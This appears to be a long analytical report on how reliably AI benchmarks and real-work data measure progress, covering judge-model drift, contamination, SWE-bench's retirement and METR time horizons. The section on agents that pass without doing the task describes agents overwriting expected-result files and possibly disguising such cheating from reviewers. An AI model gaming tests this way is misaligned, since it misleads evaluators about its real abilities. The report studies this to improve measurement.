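In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that a judge's new version will be stricter than the old one. They had successive versions of three openly available models score the same 348 research proposals. Qwen's new version was more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma's was stricter on 48 test proposals, but on the rest the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Mistral's new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each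 one.

These changes would also have affected which proposals a research team picked. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed with the version. Some of this turnover was noise, since two runs of the same version also disagree, but the new versions added 12 to 35 percentage points.

Gemma's result is a particular problem for measuring progress. The new version was much stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. If it graded AI systems the same way, a series of improving systems would seem to improve faster under the new judge than under the old one, even if every answer were regraded. Adding a constant to the scores, or subtracting one, would not correct the difference.

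Zhang and Yang later compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, which was stricter. The two models put a third of the proposals in the larger pool on opposite sides of the cut-off. Adjusting the scores using the 48 test proposals reduced this share to 19%. These are scores for research proposals, not failure rates on finished tasks, but a disagreement of this size about a pass mark would obscure most year-to-year changes in a success rate.

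Not every judge upgrade matters so much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on four sets of answers with known verdicts. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a reliable difference, although moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one deliberately tricky set. *The Wording Effect* (2026) also found that swapping judges changed its results only slightly, but it notes that this shows only that the judges agree with each other, not that they agree with people. Most scores on the Artificial Analysis index barely moved when the company changed its judges.

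A panel of judges helps less than you might expect because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. On the tricky set, Yang and colleagues found that a majority vote of five runs of the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48% of the time, versus 46% for one run. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Silent updates are harder to prove. Vectara used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to detect hallucinations and compared the results with those of an earlier paper that had used the same prompt. The judges' precision (the share of flagged answers that contain hallucinations) and recall (the share of answers with hallucinations that are flagged) had nearly swapped values. Vectara, which sells a competing detector, suspected that OpenAI's updates were the cause but did not test this.

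### Preferences between equally good answers

In benchmarks that ask a judge to pick the better of two answers, the judge may also pick a winner when there is no real difference. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, first gave three judges pairs of identical answers, and all three correctly called every ordinary pair a tie. The researchers then wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same items on a checklist but used different words. Llama-3.1-8B expressed a preference in every comparison, Qwen2.5-14B in 99% and Qwen2.5-32B in 26%. An answer could be better in ways the checklist didn't cover. The models are also small and fairly old, so the rates may not apply to the judges that leaderboards use today.

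Many of these false preferences depended on the order of the answers. In 58 of the 60 pairs, Llama chose the same position after the researchers swapped the answers. Testers can cancel this effect by showing each pair in both orders, but that doesn't cancel a consistent preference for certain wording. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer in both orders in 27 of the 60 pairs. If a new system writes in a style the judge prefers, its win rate will rise even if its answers are no better.

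Telling the judge to be stricter about declaring a winner can make it miss real differences. With a strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B no longer expressed any false preferences. But when one answer really did meet one more requirement than the other, the judge chose it only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called the rest ties. On 102 new tasks, two judges also identified the better answer less often with the strict prompt (59% instead of 82%, and 79% instead of 87%). If a tester switches to such a prompt, steady progress could look like a plateau.

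### Agents that pass without doing the task

Automatic tests, such as those that check whether a program works, avoid many of these problems because they contain no judge. But a fixed test can still become less accurate if newer agents find ways to pass it without doing the task, for example by overwriting the file that holds the expected results. This raises $b$ in the formula. Suppose an old agent completes 90% of tasks and fails the rest without cheating. If a new agent is no more capable but passes half of the tasks it can't do by cheating, the measured failure rate falls from 10% to 5%.

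METR therefore doesn't rely on the automatic score alone. For each model, it does about 1,000 runs and uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide the final scores. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole evaluation, including setup, restarts and review, takes at least one to two weeks.

The review is also a grader that can change. If METR gets better at spotting cheating, newer models will face a stricter standard than older ones did, unless someone rechecks the old runs. If agents get better at disguising cheating, the bias will favor newer models.

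### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to keep the judge fixed, along with its prompt and settings. This is possible only if the tester has a copy of the model, because even a dated version from a commercial provider is not guaranteed to stay the same, as Zhang and Yang point out. With a fixed judge, the decline that Tamber and colleagues found in HHEM-1.0 could still distort the trend.

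Testers who want a better judge can regrade old answers, as Vectara did, if they kept them. For 50 models and 1,000 questions, this takes 50,000 extra gradings, which is practical for an AI judge but not for people. Publishing both the old and new scores shows readers how much of a change comes from the judge, but not which judge is right.

A smaller check can show whether regrading is necessary. Zhang and Yang recommend giving the old and new judges a fixed set of answers of known quality, which takes about 200 gradings. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the tester should not use it. If it ranks the answers differently, the tester should regrade everything or keep the old judge. If it only moves scores up or down overall, an adjustment may be enough. The check is better at identifying the kind of problem than at measuring its size. For GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed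 about the cut-off on 12.5% of the 48 test proposals but on 33% of the larger pool.

Checking whether a judge is right requires human grades, which cost the most. People can also help the judge grade more accurately. The FaithJudge method of Tamber and colleagues gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with the errors marked. On the hard set in the last row of the table, this raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini from at most 69% to 84%, but people first had to annotate ten summaries for each of the 75 articles.

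For a system that rarely fails, human graders should start with the answers that the judge rejects. If 10,000 answers have a true failure rate of 1%, the judge that passes 97% of good answers and 20% of bad ones will reject 377, of which 80 are real failures and 297 are false alarms. The other 20 failures are among the 9,623 passes, so a random sample of 1,000 passes would contain about two. After fewer than 1,400 gradings, the testers could estimate that the failure rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.5%. With the correction formula, even 4,500 human-graded good answers would leave a range of about 0.4% to 1.6%. Either way, people would have to grade a new sample for each generation of models, since the judge may not make the same mistakes on the next one.

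## Contamination and training aimed at the tested tasks

Even with sound questions and an accurate grader, scores can overstate performance on new tasks for three reasons. The model may have memorized answers from the test, the usual result of contamination. Its developer may have trained it on many tasks of the same kind without using any from the test. Or the developer may have run several tests and published only the favorable results.

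Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, name the second practice "training on the test task" and do not consider it malpractice. A developer who wants a model to work well at a command line will naturally train it on command-line tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 such training tasks and a comparison of them with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, to find copies and close paraphrases. This check guards against memorized answers, but the training still covers the kind of work that Terminal-Bench tests.

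### How exposure changes the slope

Suppose that a model has memorized a share $c$ of a test's tasks and always passes those, while it fails the others at its true rate $f$. The measured failure rate is

$$m = (1-c)f$$

If $c$ is 20% for every model, all measured failure rates are a fifth too low, but the percentage drop from one model to the next is still correct. Newer models have usually had more exposure to an old test, because its questions and answers have had longer to spread online. If the true failure rate falls from 20% to 16% while $c$ grows from 10% to 40%, the measured rate falls from 18% to 9.6%, so a drop of one fifth looks like a drop of almost half. Once $c$ stops growing, the measured rate falls at the true pace again, which looks like a slowdown.

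Training on the test task can have a similar effect. On MMLU, newer models seemed to get more accuracy than older ones from the same amount of computing power. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same preparation for the test, old and new models showed the same relationship between computing power and accuracy, so the newer models' apparent advantage had come from better preparation.

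Selective publication exaggerates improvement if developers do more of it over time. Suppose a model's scores vary across equally reasonable set-ups with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The best of ten set-ups will, on average, score about three points above the mean. If developers publish a single result one year and the best of ten the next, an unchanged failure rate of 10% will seem to drop to about 7%.

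### Looking for leaks

One way to detect memorized answers is to write a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and several model families did worse on it at almost every size. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization was probably only part of the explanation. A parallel test is expensive, has to be exactly as hard as the original, and can also leak once it is published.

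Testers can also compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its release. The survey *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites two studies that adjusted for difficulty and found that OpenAI's models did significantly better on benchmarks older than the model. The adjustments are the weak point of this method, because new benchmarks are often harder.

*OpenGameEval* (2026) tests programming in a game engine with 46 tasks from October 2025 and 38 from April 2026. It checks whether newer models gained more on the older tasks, rather than comparing scores on the two sets directly. The extra gain on the older tasks was 0.7 percentage points for Claude models and 2.9 for GPT models, but −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The interval around the result is wide and includes zero. The comparison may also miss contamination, because only the April tasks have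 published solutions, and leaked solutions could offset the October tasks' longer exposure.

For their study of prescriptive scaling, Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025, with scores on MATH-500, which is older than all the models they examined. They fitted

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = \alpha + \beta\log\frac{m}{1-m} + \gamma d$$

where $y$ is a model's AIME score, $m$ is its MATH-500 score, and $d$ is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for earlier ones. A positive $\gamma$ means that later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, $\gamma$ was positive, but a shift of that size could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.15$). The researchers found no clear sign of inflated scores and could not rule out a modest effect. If newer models had also memorized more of MATH-500, the two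 effects would partly cancel.

Training on competition mathematics would raise both scores, so this comparison can't detect it either. Better training of some kind has raised mathematics scores. The same researchers estimated the score that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach. Between the start and end of their data, this estimate rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

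The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data, but few developers publish theirs. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for rewritten versions of test problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test of contest programming. Developers usually filter out leaked tasks by looking for strings of text that also appear in the test, but no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these rewritten versions.

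Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the half used for training and the unseen half. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed rewritten problems into ordinary training data, with four versions of each problem per 10,000 examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained without those problems. Keeping half of a test private would therefore not have revealed the effect.

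### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts checked each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

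The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that was not in the bug report, and others checked for features nobody had requested. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

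Models that remember the original fix can pass such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software it was repairing, had added the parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too. Memorized answers can therefore push the measured failure rate below the test error floor.

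OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, trying different prompts over up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of both the bug report and the fix. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. Having seen a fix may help a model find it again even if the model can't recite it. The method can also produce false alarms, because GPT-5 had the answers and might reveal them in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks.

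OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The same prompts found fewer leaks there and recovered no complete fix. The Center for AI Safety also moved its dashboard to the new test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

The best score on the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use it. An independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable unless a model guessed or remembered what the tests required. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI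 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, whose 113 problems come from private code.

The odds of success rose 1.4-fold in six months on SWE-bench Verified and 13-fold in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro. The periods differ, and faulty tests and leaked answers distorted both scores by unknown amounts, so neither figure is a usable rate of progress in programming.

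The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility that OpenAI has a strategic motive for doing so, since leaked tasks can make rivals' models look better. That is speculation, and OpenAI's audit gives specific examples that others can check. But when a company drops a benchmark without such an audit, readers can't tell whether the test was faulty or the company's models were falling behind. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

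### METR's public and private tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private, which allows another kind of check. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 34 have public instructions and solutions, along with a request that developers not train on them. These are one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, and all five of RE-Bench's eight-hour research engineering tasks.

In March 2026, METR recalculated the time horizons without these 34 tasks. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5–10%. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally changed more than the 50% horizons, and many recent models did somewhat worse.

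METR traced the drop to a few tasks. The table shows the success rates of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not solve every time.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: local research | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
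| RE-Bench: fixing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

Leaked answers could produce this pattern, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate. The RE-Bench tasks all involve optimizing something, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this kind of work, including on other tests. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a small number of tasks can affect a horizon.

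The arithmetic supports this. On a logistic curve about as shallow as Opus 4.6's, a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes implies 48% success on eight-hour tasks, while a horizon of 12 hours implies 56%. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the eight-point difference amounts to two to three tasks. Opus 4.6's gains on the four RE-Bench tasks in the table add up to nearly three tasks.

When METR leaves out the public tasks, a short-term trend changes a lot. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. If leaving them out changed that horizon as little as it changed most models', more than half of the jump to Opus 4.6, counted in doublings, disappears. A long-run forecast would hardly change, since the drop in Opus 4.6's horizon is about the same size as METR's correction for errors in the human times.

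METR's comparison can't show whether Opus 4.6 benefited from leaks, because RE-Bench has no private tasks to compare with the public ones. New private tasks of the same sort would be a better test. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on them, memorized answers could not explain its performance.

### Practice or skill?

Keeping tasks private doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that HCAST's documentation describes the topic of every task, so a developer could write or buy large numbers of similar tasks. For most of 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Most HCAST tasks in roughly this range involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. One or two extra successes would have lengthened a model's horizon significantly.

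The post doesn't accuse developers of training for METR's chart. They probably have other reasons to improve at programming and machine learning, but METR therefore measures the fields they concentrate on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be an example of the opposite. It succeeded on about 60% of attempts at one- to two-hour tasks but never on two- to four-hour tasks. There were only six of the longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42, who wrote the post, suspects that Anthropic may have avoided training for those contests because of the risk of misuse. If this guess is right, the model's horizon partly reflected a decision about training.

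METR's Thomas Kwa accepts part of the criticism. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance entirely, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which Kwa considers hard.

The main reply is that practice produces real skill, so a model trained on thousands of machine learning tasks may simply be better at machine learning. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. Developers may be trying to cover all common tasks in training, and a model could then be very useful even if it generalizes poorly. They accept the point but doubt that such coverage would fully replace the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

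Their experiment with the MBPP programming exercises shows how to tell memorized answers from skill. They trained Olmo 3 on either exact copies or rewritten versions of half the exercises, then tested it on both halves and on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

| Training | Half used in training | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% | 55% |
| Exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
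| Rewritten versions | 55% | 54% | 67% |

Exact copies produced a clear gain only on the exercises the model had seen. Rewritten versions helped with new exercises and with the other test, as a gain in programming skill should. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the lower HumanEval score after exact copies could be due to chance. On MuSR, the benefit extended to new problems from the same test but not to TrueDetective, a related reasoning test. This suggests a narrower skill, but Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, barely better than guessing, so a small improvement might not have shown up. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing, beside each benchmark result, the score on a related test where the model performs well above chance.

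Testers would have to repeat these comparisons for each generation of models to measure the effect on a trend. If scores rise faster on the published tasks than on new tasks of the same kind, memorized answers are probably adding to the slope. If scores on both sets of tasks rise faster than scores on related work that developers have not trained for, the slope partly reflects training aimed at the test. METR found that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap may partly reflect targeted training, but METR attributes it partly to poor perception, and a difference in level does not show how much of the growth in software horizons came from such training.

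## Do benchmark trends carry over to real work?

A benchmark with private tasks, correct answer keys and careful graders more accurately measures how reliably AI systems do its own tasks. Forecasters usually want to know how reliably the systems do other tasks, and the most sceptical researchers think only records of real work can show how often AI systems fail at it.

Their best argument is that benchmarks contain too much of the work on which AI improves fastest. Testers who want to score thousands of attempts need tasks with complete instructions, no colleagues to consult and results that a program or a grader can check. Developers can also train models most easily on such tasks. Adding more benchmarks of the same type doesn't correct this bias. A company's log of finished jobs also includes those with vague requests or missing files, in proportion to how often they occur at that company.

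Naam makes this argument and thinks forecasters had to rely on benchmarks only because they had no data from real work. In November 2026, Naam used new figures from OpenAI and Google to measure how far benchmarks had misled forecasters.

### Naam's comparison

The OpenAI figures describe how well coding agents do on jobs that the company's researchers give them. Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used both sets to estimate an 80% horizon for each company. Faisal reports the results as about 9 minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI.

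For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR time horizons. The two measures have risen together. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a five-point gain roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon when the index was new. The converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which puts them at about six to nine hours.

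Naam made two more comparisons, one with the AI 2027 scenario and one with the best model available anywhere on September 1, which had a converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours.

| Horizon at 80% success, as a multiple of the internal one | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the index, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the index, for the best model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

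Naam says the gap is also growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. OpenAI accepts that the gap exists. Faisal says the company found that its models do worse on the tasks employees assign than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

### How OpenAI measures success

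OpenAI has published two reports on the subject, both with the main title *Research acceleration*. The one from September 2026 explains the basic method. An AI agent reads the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would take a person, and looks for evidence of whether the task succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on November 18 with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

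| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An AI system estimated both the outcomes and the human times, so this evidence from real work still has the problems of relying on a judge. Leaving out uncertain sessions also makes the overall success rate unclear. If 30 of 100 sessions were uncertain and agents succeeded in 46% of the other 70, the success rate for all 100 could be from 32% to 62%.

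The October figure of 35% counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed over 70% of these tasks when successes with help are included, though the change of method makes this estimate rough. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed alone. The researcher may have corrected a mistake, or may only have added a preference missing from the original request. Agents need less of the second kind of help on METR's tasks, which come with full instructions.

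### The choice of 50% or 80%

The October figures give a rough line of success against task length. The geometric midpoints of the two bands are 2.83 and 5.66 hours, one doubling apart. The log-odds of success fall from −0.16 in the first band to −0.62 in the second, a drop of 0.46 per doubling. Even odds are therefore 0.16/0.46, or about a third of a doubling, below 2.83 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. An 80% success rate means log-odds of 1.39. Reaching it requires halving the task length about three more times, which gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

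METR's latest headline figure is about 40 hours, or a working week. That is nearly 150 times the 16-minute figure, but a factor of eight comes from comparing 40 hours at a 50% threshold with 16 minutes at an 80% threshold. With both at 50%, the gap is about 18-fold. Naam's ratios don't have this flaw, since they compare 80% with 80%.

The 80% horizon is much less certain than the 50% horizon because it lies far outside the two bands. If the success rate on the longer tasks were 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours, while the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 10 to 24 minutes.

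The apparent speed of progress is even more sensitive. The March figures give a second line, steeper than October's. A forecaster could take both slopes at face value or assume that the true slope stayed the same and use their average for both months:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
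| 50% horizon, same slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The four percentages can therefore support either Naam's view that real-world progress is slow or a pace that matches METR's 3.6 months. On METR's tasks, a shared slope predicted new results better than separate slopes, which favors the faster reading. Four rounded percentages can't settle which reading is right, and they don't establish that AI performance on real work is falling further behind its benchmark performance.

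Comparing failure rates avoids the extrapolation to 80%. On a three-hour task, a model with a 40-hour horizon should fail 7% of the time if its curve is as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, or 18% if it is as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's. OpenAI's agents failed, or needed help, on 54% of tasks of about that length. That is three to eight times the rate predicted from the benchmark, which is a serious error but sounds much smaller than a 33-fold one.

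### Three objections

One of the three objections Naam lists to the comparison is that the capability index may be the wrong measure. The rule that the horizon doubles every five points dates from the launch of the index, and newer models lie well beyond the range in which Epoch AI observed it. For a model 20 points above GPT-5, the rule implies a horizon 16 times longer than GPT-5's, but if doubling takes seven points, the horizon is only about seven times longer. An error of that size would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 15, so a gap would remain. The 18-fold difference at 50% doesn't use the index.

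Another objection is that OpenAI's and Google's data may understate what the best AI can do, because Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because for those Naam converted the scores of models that match each company's data. It could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with work done using OpenAI's or Google's models.

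Outsiders can't check how far ahead Anthropic is in real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quote METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They work on the forecasts Naam criticises, and this estimate led them to shorten their timelines eleven days before his post. But nobody can convert an overall speed-up into a horizon and compare it with OpenAI's, because it isn't a success rate. Anthropic has also published a chart of how far AI automates its work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the top level, which seems to mean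 full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%.

The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, has a larger effect. Researchers may ask for an experiment that needs data nobody has, or for a speed-up the hardware can't deliver. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but a company's log contains them, and they lower the highest possible score, as faulty questions do in a benchmark. If 20% of the tasks in both October bands were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of all the tasks, and the actual agents succeeded on 57.5% and 43.75% of the possible ones. The 50% horizon would then rise from 2.2 hours to 4.1, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44.

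Whether to count impossible tasks depends on the forecast. Someone comparing models' abilities should exclude any they can identify. A manager estimating how much work will come back unfinished should include them, because the next model won't be able to do them either.

### Researchers choose what to delegate

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed the tasks they assigned to agents between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure the improvement in the models alone. The task mix also shifts in real-use data, where no tester controls it.

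The mix of tasks matters because success varies widely between kinds of work. From August 1 to October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from 40% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 46.6% to 57.4% with no change in the models. On the October line, a drop from 79% to 25% corresponds to making a task 39 times longer. Two kinds of work at the same company can therefore differ by as much as benchmarks and real work do in Naam's comparison, although monitoring tasks may simply be shorter.

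The September report shows that the mix of tasks did change, in ways that push the success rate in opposite directions. In January, the agents' output was mainly research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring had grown notably, and agents do monitoring well. Researchers were also handing over more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length controls for the change in length, but October's three-hour tasks could still have been harder than March's if researchers had come to trust the agents more, or easier if researchers had learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

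Company logs avoid the benchmark makers' selection of tasks, but they include only the tasks that employees choose to delegate. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that someone can specify as a task, while people keep the essential work in between that is hard to formalize. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". A 95% success rate on delegated tasks would therefore not mean that AI could do 95% of a researcher's job.

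### Workers' ratings of labor-market tasks

Researchers can reduce this kind of selection by drawing tasks from a list of what people do at work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job rated each response from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. A score of 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits.

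Models reached that standard 60% of the time. They matched an average worker 49.7% of the time and did better 27% of the time. Their success rate ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in task length lowers a 60% success rate in each of four sets of results.

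| Results | Fall in log-odds | Success on tasks ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 | 13% |
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 | 28% |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, October | 1.5 | 25% |
| Labor-market tasks, all models | 0.27 | 53% |

Task length has a similar effect in OpenAI's data and METR's, despite the large difference in overall success. The curve is flatter for the labor-market tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may reflect how many steps in a task depend on earlier ones. A long report may contain more paragraphs than a short one without being much harder, while a long debugging job can fail at any stage. The curve would also be flatter if workers misjudged how long tasks take or if raters overlooked mistakes in long responses.

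A time horizon is not a useful summary when the slope is this flat. The fitted curve puts the 50% horizon at about 100 hours and the 80% horizon at under three seconds. Neither number would help an employer, who could expect about 60% success on most tasks. In roughly half of the job families, task length had no statistically detectable effect. Forecasters applying METR's horizons to office work therefore can't assume that shorter tasks will be much safer to delegate.

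Task length and reliability usually improve together, but when the slope is flat, task length can grow quickly while the failure rate falls slowly. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of tasks that models could do at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. But the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Doubling the horizon can roughly halve the failure rate on METR's curve, but on the labor-market curve it reduces a 40% failure rate only to about 38%. The doubling time alone is therefore almost no guide to how fast failures will decline.

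Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, models will produce usable work on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length, and work at least as good as an average worker's on 85–96%. An office with 10,000 such tasks a year would still get 300 to 1,200 unusable responses. The researchers consider this a fast scenario because limits on computing power or slower technical progress could delay these gains. The curves for newer and older models were almost parallel, which supports using one rate of progress for short and long tasks. However, the projection extrapolates more than four years from about 15 months of data, which end before the faster progress of 2026.

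The researchers also limited the study to O\*NET tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The models answered in text, and the raters judged each response without putting it to use. A response could therefore receive a 7 even if it contained an error that would surface only when a customer or colleague relied on it.

### When people grade the work

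Automatic tests can also accept work that a colleague would send back. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to merge without further work. Typical problems were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality. In 2026, METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and they would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. The agents didn't get to revise their code after review, as human programmers normally do, so they might have been able to fix the problems.

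If reviewers rejected half of the work that passed automatic tests at every task length, the true success rate could never exceed 50%, however long the horizon measured by those tests. A forecast therefore depends on whether the rejected share falls as models improve. Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 80%. If reviewers still reject half of the passing work, usable work rises from 30% to 40%. If the rejected share drops to a quarter, usable work doubles to 60%, and real progress is faster than the benchmark suggests.

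Some work has no automatic test. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed evaluations and scored philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and Newsroom America reports that the models scored the arguments worse than people did. These results fit the sceptics' argument that benchmarks favor checkable work, but they are a weak basis for a trend. Faisal reports that the new suite has few judgment tasks and that most of its human completion times are estimates. A pass mark can also hide progress on such tasks. If models improve from far below the mark to just below it, the share of useful designs stays at zero, and a small further improvement could then raise it quickly.

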